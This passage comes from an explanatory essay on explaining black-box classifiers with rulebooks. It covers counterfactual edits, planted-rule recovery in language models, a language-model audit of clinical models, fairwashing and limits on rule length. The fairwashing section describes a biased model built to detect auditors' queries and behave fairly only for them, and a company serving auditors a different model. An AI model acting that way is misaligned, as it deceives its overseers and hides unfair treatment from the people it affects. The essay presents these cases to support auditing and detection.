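The scores are better for ranking rules than for deciding whether a single rule is true. If the edits and the classifiers were perfect, every edit based on the true rule would change the label, and the rule would score 100 per cent. But in the 11 successful cases, the true rules scored between 24 and 72 per cent. The true rule "metal object" scored 24 per cent for one classifier, while the incomplete rule "red object" scored 43 per cent in the failed case.

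In a second experiment, Zablocki et al. explained a classifier that labels faces as old or young. The table compares how strongly some concepts were associated with the label "old" and how often editing those concepts changed the label as predicted. The association score is 0 when the label gives no information about whether the concept is present and 100 when it gives complete information.

| Concept | Association | Labels changed as predicted (PNS) |
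|---|---|---|
| Receding hairline | 29.9 | 5.0% |
| Neck wrinkles | 28.1 | 3.5% |
| Wrinkles on forehead | 26.4 | 7.0% |
| Wrinkles around eyes | 20.7 | 7.0% |
| Glasses | 16.5 | 16.0% |
| Glasses and both forehead and eye wrinkles | 65.6 | 28.9% |

A receding hairline had the strongest association of any single concept, but editing it changed few labels. Editing glasses changed far more, even though their association was weaker. Zablocki et al. think the classifier learned this from its training data, in which older people wore glasses more often.

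The classifier may still use wrinkles despite their low scores. It probably weighs several signs of age together, so removing one leaves enough of the others to keep the label. Editing glasses and both kinds of wrinkles together changed 28.9 per cent of labels. Testing only one condition at a time would have missed much of this effect, and the bank's staff might likewise miss a combined effect among the 21 applicants who stayed refused.

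The third classifier decided whether a car could turn right. To give it a known bias, scenes with vehicles on the left were wrongly labelled "cannot turn right" in its training data. GIFT found three concepts with a substantial effect: dense traffic (CaCE 51 per cent), dense traffic in the left lane (45 per cent) and dense traffic close to the car (27 per cent). The second corresponds to the planted bias. Adding dense traffic to a picture probably often puts vehicles in the left lane too, so the highest score may partly reflect the same bias.

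In an earlier study, people who looked at ordinary images and the classifier's labels failed to find this bias. Methods that asked a language model to suggest biases without showing it any altered images also failed. With the altered images, 65 per cent of people found the bias. But GIFT needs access to the classifier's internal calculations to produce the alterations, so the bank's staff could not apply it directly to a model that returns only decisions.

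The results also depend on each edit changing only what it is supposed to change. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) uses edited images to test the explanations that models give in words. It tries to restrict each edit to one attribute by prompting the image editor with both what the edit should produce and what it should not.

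### Recovering rules that researchers have planted

The researchers in the driving experiment knew about the bias in advance, so they could tell that GIFT had succeeded. *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (Sovrano, 2025) used planted rules to compare several methods, including a new one called RuleSHAP.

The rules affected how five language models explained topics such as air pollution. Each model first scored thousands of topics from 1 to 5 on 11 properties, including how common, positive and interdisciplinary they were. A program then added an instruction to the prompt whenever a topic's scores met a planted condition. There were three levels of difficulty:

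- **Simple:** Write one sentence if the topic scores 4 or less for commonness, and several paragraphs otherwise.
- **Conjunctive:** Write several paragraphs if the topic scores at most 2 for commonness and at least 3 for positivity. If it scores at least 4 for positivity, also describe it in a subjective, negative way.
- **Non-convex:** Follow the conjunctive rules, but also use convoluted language if the topic scores 1, 3 or 5 for interdisciplinarity. These scores do not form a continuous range, so a single range cannot include them without also including 2 and 4.

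Each method received the topics' scores, along with measurements of the models' answers such as length and readability, and had to recover the planted conditions. These conditions have the same form as itemset rules, although the measurements are not class labels.

RuleSHAP extends an older method, RuleFit, which builds many small decision trees, turns the paths through them into rules and keeps the rules that best predict the output. RuleSHAP first uses SHAP to estimate how much each property contributes to the output. It then makes the more important properties more likely to appear in the trees, and the rules that use them more likely to be kept.

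Sovrano counted a success only if a method's top-ranked rule had the right properties, equivalent thresholds and the right effect. The three levels covered 14 combinations of a planted condition and an affected measurement, or 70 cases across the five language models.

| Planted rules | Cases | RuleSHAP | RuleFit | Single decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 15 | 10 (67%) | 6 (40%) | 0 |
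| Conjunctive | 25 | 18 (72%) | 8 (32%) | 0 |
| Non-convex | 30 | 12 (40%) | 8 (27%) | 0 |

RuleSHAP recovered 40 of the 70 rules and RuleFit recovered 22. The non-convex results may overstate performance, because that level also includes the conditions on commonness and positivity from the conjunctive level. RuleSHAP's scores varied between language models, from 5 of 14 rules for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 11 of 14 for GPT-4o.

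RuleFit's failures illustrate the difference between matching outputs and naming causes. Sovrano also measured whether the top-ranked rule covered the same topics as the planted one, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The median was 0.76 for RuleSHAP and 0.75 for RuleFit. The two methods found the affected topics almost equally well, although RuleSHAP identified the exact conditions nearly twice as often. Most misses were close but had at least one wrong property or threshold.

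RuleSHAP produced an average of about 1,550 rules per language model, so a person could realistically read only the top few. It also cannot run the kind of test the bank used for guarantors, because nobody can make air pollution a less common topic without changing the topic. When SHAP requires an altered set of scores, RuleSHAP looks for an existing topic with similar scores. Sovrano therefore calls the extracted rules "audit hypotheses", which still need testing with targeted edits.

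Another experiment used rules extracted from a model with no planted behaviour. According to one rule, Llama 3.1 8B wrote more subjectively about topics that were uncommon, negative and conceptually dense. Sovrano instructed the model to be objective whenever this rule applied, and its average subjectivity score on those 173 topics fell from 0.53 to 0.15. This shows that the rule can be used to decide when to give the instruction, but not that those three properties caused the subjective writing. The instruction might have worked just as well on other topics.

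### A blinded audit of clinical models

A language model can also look for another model's faults by choosing its own test cases. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested this in November 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They split the records of 19,435 stroke patients from a trial into a training set of the 11,749 who joined first and a test set of the other 7,686. They used four kinds of model (logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network) to predict each of two outcomes from 25 clinical features: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months.

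Liu and Yang kept these eight models as clean versions and made three flawed copies of each, which gave them 32 models, 24 of them with one planted flaw. The flaws changed the models' predictions on the log-odds scale, where 0 corresponds to a risk of 50 per cent and −1 to about 27 per cent. There were eight flaws of each kind:

- The model underestimated the risk for a subgroup by one unit. In one case, this was women who had lost half of their field of vision.
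- A risk factor worked in reverse. One copy, for example, treated older age as a reason to predict a lower risk of death.
- The predicted risk rose or fell by one unit at an arbitrary cut point, such as 29 hours after the stroke.

GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times, for 96 runs in total. It could enter any invented patients but saw only the predictions. It had to write a formula that reproduced the model's predictions and list any problems. The prompt did not mention that some models had planted flaws, although it asked for problems of the same three kinds. Liu and Yang fixed the judging rules before the first run, and a program applied them. They also logged every query and found no attempt in these runs to look inside a model.

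GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96 per cent). It found 23 of the 24 flaws in all three runs and missed the other every time. The missed flaw was the smallest of the reversals and affected a disorder of visual and spatial perception. Because the repeated runs always agreed, the effective sample is 24 models, which gives a 95 per cent interval of 80 to 99 per cent.

A script written for this task, which also used only queries, found all 24 flaws. The comparison favours the script because its programmers knew the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors. Still, a bank that knows what kind of flaw to look for may not need a language model.

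The formulas were also faithful. With a mean R² of 0.976, they reproduced nearly all of the variation in the models' log-odds, while a simpler formula that a human analyst might use reached 0.959. But GPT-6 Astra's formulas had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's. The terms include slopes that start at a cut point and products of two features, each with a numerical weight. Nobody could read one of these formulas and quickly work out a patient's risk. The study therefore does not show that a language model can describe these models faithfully in a short prose rulebook.

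The analyst's formula also shows that a good overall match can miss a serious fault. Its R² was at least 0.904 for all 32 models, but it had no terms for the combinations of features that defined the eight planted subgroups, so it could not describe those flaws properly.

GPT-6 Astra reported far more problems than Liu and Yang had planted. Its 96 runs produced 1,132 reports, of which a program could check 1,089. For subgroups and steps, the preset check required an average effect of at least 0.25 log-odds in the reported direction. For risk factors, it required the average effect to contradict medical knowledge. Liu and Yang expected at most 10 per cent of reports to fail, but 60 per cent did. They then examined the failures more closely:

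| Result | Reports | Share of checkable reports |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the preset check | 434 | 40% |
| Present on average, but too small to pass | 412 | 38% |
| True for at least 5 per cent of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Most of the failed reports therefore described something real but minor. Nearly all of the 412 small effects were steps in models built from decision trees, whose predictions naturally change in steps. Their median size was 0.15 log-odds, which would raise a 50 per cent risk to about 54 per cent. Liu and Yang chose these categories after seeing the results, and they set no minimum size for a small effect.

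Reports that a risk factor worked in the wrong direction were much less reliable. The program could check 113 of these reports, and for 62 of them it did not find the described effect in the model. This is a bad sign for prose rulebooks, which often make claims about direction, such as "approves people with a guarantor despite heavy debts".

When GPT-6 Astra found a planted flaw, it almost always listed that flaw first. But it also reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, and the first problem listed passed the check in only 6 of those runs. Someone who did not know whether a model was flawed therefore could not simply trust the first item. Clean models also received more reports than flawed ones, an average of 17.3 per run compared with 10.0.

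Liu and Yang suggest that a program should check each report on the model before a person reads it. This seems right, and the bank could do the same with a rulebook. A language model would propose the rules, and a program would run an intervention test on each condition.

A correct description of a model may be wrong about the world. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 relationships in the clean models that were not on the list of established risk factors. Only 11 per cent held in patients from a later period, compared with 6 per cent of random pairs of features. When Liu and Yang kept only the relationships that also held in the training data, the figure rose to 33 per cent, about the same as the 30 per cent for relationships found by a conventional statistical search. Many of the others may have been accurate descriptions of noise the models had learned.

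The study covers one language model and one dataset, and most of the planted flaws were large. The prompt named the three kinds of problem, so the study does not show how well GPT-6 Astra would find a kind of problem that nobody had mentioned.

### Rule lists chosen to make a model look fair

People can also write a rulebook that names the wrong conditions on purpose. Suppose another lender's model refuses people over 60 more often than younger people with the same finances. If older applicants tend to have lower incomes, a rule about low income would match many of those refusals. The lender could then publish that rule and leave age out.

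Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues named this practice in *Fairwashing* (2019). Their program, LaundryML, searches many possible rule lists for ones that closely match the original model and appear fair. Experiments on real datasets showed that this was feasible. The method works because many rule lists can match a model about equally well, so a dishonest author can choose the one that makes the model look fairest. They left detecting the deception to future work.

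Later researchers have suggested several defences. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes one that compares the rules' fidelity for different groups of people. If the lender's rules matched the model on 97 per cent of younger applicants but only 75 per cent of older ones, the rules might be hiding unfair treatment of the older group. However, any imperfect description will fit some groups better than others, and the paper notes that no method can rule out fairwashing in general. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, reports a proof that detecting one form of fairwashing is NP-hard under certain assumptions.

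An intervention test checks a suspected feature more directly. If a regulator submits the same application twice, changing only the age from 40 to 65, and the decision changes, the model responds to age even if the published rules don't mention it. The test would miss discrimination through another feature, such as the surnames and places of birth used by the medical school's program, unless the regulator also tested that feature.

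The model's owner can also try to cheat the test. The review describes an attack by Slack, Hilgard and colleagues in which a biased model is built to detect an auditor's queries. It passes inputs that look unlike the real data to a harmless model, so LIME and SHAP make the biased model look fair. This is another reason to keep edited inputs realistic.

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated this attack to test AXE, a method for scoring explanations. AXE always scored the correct explanations above the manipulated ones. These explanations ranked features by importance, so the result may not hold for rule lists.

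Even with realistic inputs, auditors can be misled if the owner gives them a separate way to query the model. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, point out that a company could connect a fair model to the auditors' interface while using a discriminatory one for its customers. An auditor who uses only that interface cannot detect the switch. They propose comparing its answers with an independent source of data, even an imperfect one. For example, a regulator could collect decision letters from real applicants and check whether the lender's test interface gives the same answers.

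## What a short set of prose rules cannot describe

Even an honest author with full access to a model may be unable to write a rulebook that is both readable and correct. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A faithful rulebook gives the classifier's label on every input in its scope.
2. A readable rulebook is short.
3. Some classifiers have no short equivalent.
4. Therefore, no method can produce a readable and faithful rulebook for every classifier.

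Premises 1 and 2 mostly define "faithful" and "readable". Premise 3 is a claim about classifiers, and counting the possibilities proves it.

### Counting classifiers and texts

An application form with ten yes-or-no questions has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers. A classifier can approve or refuse each set independently, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible classifiers, or about 10³⁰⁸.

Suppose also that a readable rulebook has at most 60 words, chosen from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are about 10,000⁶⁰ = 10²⁴⁰ such texts, or 2⁷⁹⁷, and most of them are gibberish. A reader who always interprets a text the same way gets at most one label for each form from it, so each text describes at most one classifier for that reader. So at most about one classifier in 10⁶⁸ can have a rulebook of 60 words or fewer.

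Each word chosen from a vocabulary of 10,000 provides log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits. A classifier with n yes-or-no features takes 2ⁿ bits to specify, one for each possible input. Most classifiers with ten features therefore need a text of about 1,024 / 13.3 ≈ 77 words, and most with twenty features need about 1,048,576 / 13.3 ≈ 79,000 words, the length of a novel.

Allowing a text to be wrong about a tenth of the inputs cuts the length it needs by only about half. With n binary features, such a text can describe about 2 to the power of 0.47 × 2ⁿ classifiers at once. That still leaves 0.53 × 2ⁿ bits to specify, so most classifiers with twenty features would need about 42,000 words.

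*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) gives a general version of the argument using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. An explanation significantly simpler than a model must disagree with it somewhere, or it would itself be a shorter program for the model. Rao also claims that, for almost all yes-or-no functions, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of labels is wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. This is too strong, because a description that listed 60 per cent of the labels and guessed the rest would be wrong on only about 20 per cent of inputs. The proof works for descriptions up to about 18 per cent of the table's length. With twenty features, that is still about 14,000 words.

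The counting argument does not identify any particular classifier that lacks a short rulebook. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so failing to find a short rulebook for a model does not prove that there isn't one. Model size is no guide either, because a network with a billion weights might compute only whether five of ten boxes are ticked. For small tables, the count does not rule out a short rulebook for any labelling. The ranges used earlier sort the bank's applicants into 200 kinds, which can be labelled in 2²⁰⁰ ways, and there are far more 60-word texts than that.

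The argument also holds only if the reader knows nothing about the classifier in advance. "Do what the loan model does" is a short and perfectly faithful rule for someone who can query the model, but all the information then comes from the reader's queries.

### Trained models are not random functions

The classifiers people use, however, are not picked at random. Banks train their models on data that contain patterns, and training may favour simple functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied networks with seven yes-or-no inputs. These allow 2¹²⁸ functions, most of them complex. But when they set a network's weights at random 100 million times, each simple function was far more likely to appear than each complex one. In a network with standard settings, this preference was strong enough to offset the much greater number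 of complex functions.

They also trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and choosing among them at random gave predictions no better than chance. Networks strongly biased toward simple functions predicted well when the true function was simple and poorly when it was very complex. This suggests that a network that predicts new cases well has probably learned a fairly simple function.

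However, Mingard and colleagues measured simplicity by how far a program could compress the list of labels, and labels that compress well are not necessarily easy to describe in words. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) also questions whether the simplicity that networks favour matches simplicity in symbolic rules. The preference for simplicity is not inevitable either, since *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work on networks designed to favour complex functions.

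Trained models can also store a lot of arbitrary detail. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on random data, which contain no patterns to learn, and estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Other estimates cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) start at about 2 bits. At 3.6 bits, a small model with 500,000 parameters could hold 1.8 million bits, or about 135,000 words by the count above. A classifier trained for a real task may not use all of this capacity, but it has room for far more exceptions than a short text does.

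### How far sixteen variables go

The rules that J-Miner extracts from language-model classifiers provide a test of the reply. Over six tasks, rules with one variable matched an average of 76.7 per cent of decisions, and rules with sixteen matched 88.8 per cent. Such rules would not match random functions this well, so the reply is at least partly right. But the results varied widely between tasks. The table gives the percentage of decisions that each method matched.

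| Task | Always the most common label | Rule with up to five conditions | Sixteen weighted variables | Small text model trained as a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam in text messages | 50.0 | 98.0 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| Formality | 51.5 | 94.0 | 95.3 | 95.5 |
| Toxicity | 57.2 | 89.5 | 90.5 | 88.5 |
| Film reviews | 52.2 | 83.3 | 89.5 | 93.2 |
| Sentiment | 56.2 | 81.8 | 84.3 | 91.3 |
| Sarcasm | 54.8 | 69.3 | 75.0 | 90.2 |

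A single variable matched 90 per cent of the spam classifier's decisions on the data used to build the rules, so one word nearly explains it. The sarcasm classifier is much harder to describe, because sixteen variables failed to reproduce a quarter of its decisions. A small text model trained to copy it matched about 90 per cent of them, so much of what the sixteen variables missed must be regular enough for another model to learn. It might consist of many weaker cues, combinations of cues or patterns that no single word describes. Some of the rest may be rare exceptions or borderline cases, but the figures do not show how much.

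These results also overstate how well prose rules would do, because J-Miner reads the classifier's internal activations. When a variable was active, the word that names it appeared in the text only 9.8 per cent of the time. In the message "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", for example, the variable "amazing" was active at "soooo". When Gao and colleagues kept only the cases in which the named word was present, average fidelity fell to 63.3 per cent. A sentence such as "It labels reviews negative if they contain 'bad' or 'worse'" would therefore be a poor translation of the rule. The bank could not use J-Miner, because its staff see only the loan model's decisions.

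### Weak signs and gradual boundaries

The rule about five ticked boxes is short because every tick counts equally. If a missed payment counted for seven points, a change of address for two and so on, the text would have to list ten weights, or 1,000 weights for 1,000 features. GPT-6 Astra's faithful formulas for the stroke models had the same problem, with a median of 128 terms.

A short set of rules that names only the strongest predictors may explain few of a classifier's decisions. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2021) discusses models that predict personal traits from the Facebook pages people like. In one study, users had liked an average of 170 out of 55,814 pages. Liking "Science" or "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence, but these pages were relevant to only a small fraction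 of the users the model classed as highly intelligent. If all pages were equally popular, a rule that named ten of them would apply to only about 3 per cent of users.

Ramon and colleagues instead group the features into broader ones, such as pages about machine learning. In tests on nine datasets, they found that rules using the broader features matched the models' predictions more closely. Someone writing prose rules can do the same with a phrase like "likes science pages", although this hides any differences in the weights the model gives those pages.

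Gradual scores cause a different problem. Suppose a model gives each applicant a risk score and refuses those above 0.5. Two applicants with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 may differ by only a few pounds of income, so a rule that gets both right has to follow the boundary very closely. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, study when a decision tree built from simple conditions can do this. One of their examples is a classifier that accepts points inside a circle:

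- If the conditions can refer only to a point's height, no tree is accurate for every possible set of points.
- If the conditions can use any straight line, some tree will reach any desired accuracy, but there is no limit on how many lines it may need, because the points may crowd closer and closer to the circle.
- If no points fall within a gap around the circle, a fixed number of lines separates the inside from the outside perfectly.

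Bressan and colleagues prove that every classifier falls into one of these three cases, provided the set of conditions is simple enough. If the tree's size has a limit at each level of accuracy, one fixed size is enough for all levels. A tree of that size may still be too large to read. Eight lines are enough if the gap is 10 per cent of the circle's radius, but a gap of 1 per cent takes 23 lines and 0.1 per cent takes 71.

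How short a description can be depends heavily on which words it can use. For example, a rulebook that could use the word "circle" could describe a circular boundary without any straight lines.

### Patterns without a name

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that machines form concepts for which people have no words. Their example is move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts, and Hewitt and colleagues suggest that it reflected a general pattern that people do not yet understand. They accept that ordinary language may be able to describe any such concept, but only at cumbersome length. New words could help if people can learn what they mean. In an earlier study, researchers extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them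 to four top grandmasters.

A model asked to name its own concepts can produce words that work only for the model. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes a new word trained to make Gemma, a small language model, answer in a single sentence. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms, it listed "lack". They saw little connection in meaning, but "lack" influenced Gemma's answers, so they call it a "machine-only synonym". A rulebook that used "lack" in this way might score well with Gemma as the reader but be useless to a person.

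A short description of how a model works can also be accurate without helping anyone predict its labels. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examines models that receive a table of labelled examples and then classify new rows. TabPFNv2 acts as if it takes a vote among the examples, giving more weight to those it treats as similar to the new row. TabICLv2 acts as if it picks the class whose average example is nearest. These descriptions passed a strict faithfulness test on 40 and 43 of 49 datasets respectively. The test included an intervention and required a kappa of at least 0.8 between the description's labels and the model's.

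If a bank used TabPFNv2, the rulebook could be "It treats people like the past applicants they most resemble." But the model computes this resemblance internally, using a measure it has learned, so a reader with only the application form would not know which past applicants to compare with a new one.

### Exceptions and unfamiliar inputs

Describing rare exceptions takes many words and adds little fidelity. Suppose the loan model makes exceptions for 500 small, unrelated groups, such as people with a guarantor whose account is exactly 26 months old. If each group contains one applicant in 10,000, together they make up 5 per cent of applicants. Ten extra sentences covering ten of the groups would raise fidelity by only 0.1 percentage points. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* argues that large language models have far too many exceptions of this general kind, in which similar inputs get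 different labels.

A rulebook may also fail on inputs unlike any its author has seen. For example, a self-employed applicant with an old account might have lost £5,000 last year and owe £20,000. Their debt is −400 per cent of their income, which is less than 40 per cent, so rule A does not apply and the exact rules give "approve". Someone reading the bank's prose would see little income and heavy debts and say "refuse". The model's own decision is unknown until somebody enters such an application.

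Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this kind of failure on small language models trained to match opening and closing brackets. They simplified part of each model's internal calculation and compared the result with the original. A version reduced to four dimensions made nearly all the same predictions on familiar arrangements of brackets, but often gave different answers on new ones, which the original still handled almost perfectly. Another simplification stayed faithful on new arrangements but did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training. A simplified description can therefore make a model look either worse or better than it is on unfamiliar inputs.

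These were simplified calculations, not prose rules, but a rulebook fitted to a sample carries the same risk. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) recommends testing explanations on inputs where the supposed mechanism still applies but any competing shortcut fails.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin objects to explaining black boxes because a perfect explanation would make the model unnecessary, and an imperfect one is wrong about some inputs. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90 per cent of inputs is wrong about the other 10 per cent. Rudin concludes that people who cannot tell when the explanation is wrong can trust neither it nor the model.

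A perfect rulebook would make the model unnecessary for its owner, except that prose takes time to apply. Even an imperfect substitute may be good enough. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) describes 8,922 simple models, each trained to imitate a complicated model's predictions for one medical code. It suggests that an expert might prefer a simple model to the original if it performed well enough. But a refused applicant or a regulator cannot replace a bank's model, so a perfect rulebook would still be useful to them as an explanation.

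Rudin also writes that explanations "must be wrong". Strictly, this applies only to models with no readable equivalent. Rudin handles the exception by counting any model with a perfect explanation as already interpretable. This is reasonable, but we may not know that a model is interpretable in this sense until someone finds the explanation.

The other half of the dilemma matters more in practice because most rulebooks are imperfect. It depends on readers having no idea where the errors are, and a rulebook's author can give them some idea.

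### Rulebooks with a stated scope

The bank could publish this text instead of its original one:

> These rules cover applicants like the 1,000 we tested. The model refuses 90 per cent of people who earn under £20,000 and owe more than 40 per cent of their income. It approves 96 per cent of everyone else, except new customers without a guarantor, for whom the rules make no prediction.

This rulebook labels 950 of the 1,000 applicants and is right for 900 of those, or 94.7 per cent. It abstains on the 50 who meet only rule B's condition. The old rules were right for 60 per cent of that group. A reader now knows how much to rely on each statement and when to ask the bank.

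*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies to Rudin along these lines. It compares explanations of models to scientific theories, which often simplify the world but are still useful if people know where they depart from it. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes the more limited claim that a faithful description can help someone understand aspects of the model, such as which features it uses and how they relate to its outputs, but is not a full explanation.

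The reply works well for someone who wants to predict decisions. Rudin's conclusion that an explanation with a 10 per cent error rate cannot be trusted is too strong for a person deciding whether to apply, who can treat a refusal as likely but not certain. The conclusion is harder to dismiss when someone needs the right answer for a particular case. The error rates also describe only the sample, so the low-income rule could plausibly hold for about 84 to 94 per cent of similar future applicants. A correct error rate for the labels is also no evidence that the rule names the right cause, as the guarantor test showed.

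Abstaining also has drawbacks. If abstentions count as mismatches, fidelity falls from 93 to 90 per cent, so the bank should report how many applicants the rules cover as well as how often the rules are right. The author has to describe where the rules abstain in terms readers can apply, because "We make no prediction for borderline cases" would leave them to guess which cases are borderline.

Another approach lets the rules make the decisions they cover. *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (2018) and *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) describe systems that use one set of rules to assign positive labels and another to assign negative labels, and send all other inputs to a black box. The rules always match the system's output on the inputs they cover, because they determine it. But this changes the system. If the bank let rule A decide, it would refuse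 the 15 people who meet A's condition but currently get loans.

The share of inputs that the rules cover can also be hard to control. When *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) tested one such method on the Adult data, the share of inputs decided by rules jumped from zero to about half at a certain value of one setting. The share also varied between runs with the same settings.

### Surrogates that match exactly

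For some black boxes, a program can find a surrogate and prove that it gives the same label on every possible input. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) does this for random forests, which classify by a vote among many decision trees. The method divides the input space at every threshold that any tree uses. The forest's vote is constant within each resulting region, so a single tree that matches the forest's label in every region matches it on every input. The method searches for the smallest such tree.

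Each leaf, or endpoint, of a tree corresponds to an exact rule, so the rulebook would need as many rules as the tree has leaves. Vidal and colleagues started with forests of ten small trees. The table shows the average number of leaves in the original forest, in the smallest exact tree and in a pruned tree. Pruning removed any split that had no training examples on one side.

| Dataset | Forest | Smallest exact tree | Pruned tree |
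|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 890 | 36 |
| Seeds | 56 | 215 | 22 |
| Diabetes | 54 | 170 | 79 |
| FICO (credit) | 47 | 39 | 16 |
| COMPAS | 47 | 37 | 31 |
| HTRU2 | 43 | 12 | 13 |

(The pruned trees started from the shallowest exact trees rather than the smallest, which is why the last one is slightly larger than the exact tree beside it.)

On HTRU2, twelve rules describe the whole forest exactly, so a black box can have a perfect explanation that is short enough to read. Rudin would say that the forest's owner should now use the twelve rules instead of the forest, which seems reasonable. The breast cancer forest has only ten small trees, but an exact description of it takes 890 rules.

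Most of those 890 rules probably describe inputs that never occur. Vidal and colleagues give the example of a patient recorded as both male and pregnant. The forest assigns a label to such a patient, so an exact tree must assign the same one. Pruning removes most of these rules, but the tree is then no longer guaranteed to match the forest on every input. Average accuracy fell only from 80.4 to 80.3 per cent, although this does not measure how often the pruned trees agreed with the forests. A rulebook that covers all possible inputs may therefore need many times more rules than one that covers only inputs like those already seen.

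Finding exact surrogates is slow in the worst case. Vidal and colleagues prove that even checking whether a tree matches a forest everywhere is NP-hard, and the running time of their method grows exponentially with the number of features. A faster version, which took less than a minute on a dataset with 50 features, keeps the guarantee but produces trees with about 20 per cent more leaves. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, report that general-purpose solvers for one major class of such problems have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, but that scale remains an important challenge. For neural networks, Vidal and colleagues say exact surrogates are typically infeasible.

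These proofs also need exact conditions, so a program cannot prove that a prose rulebook matches a forest until someone replaces phrases like "little income" with numbers.
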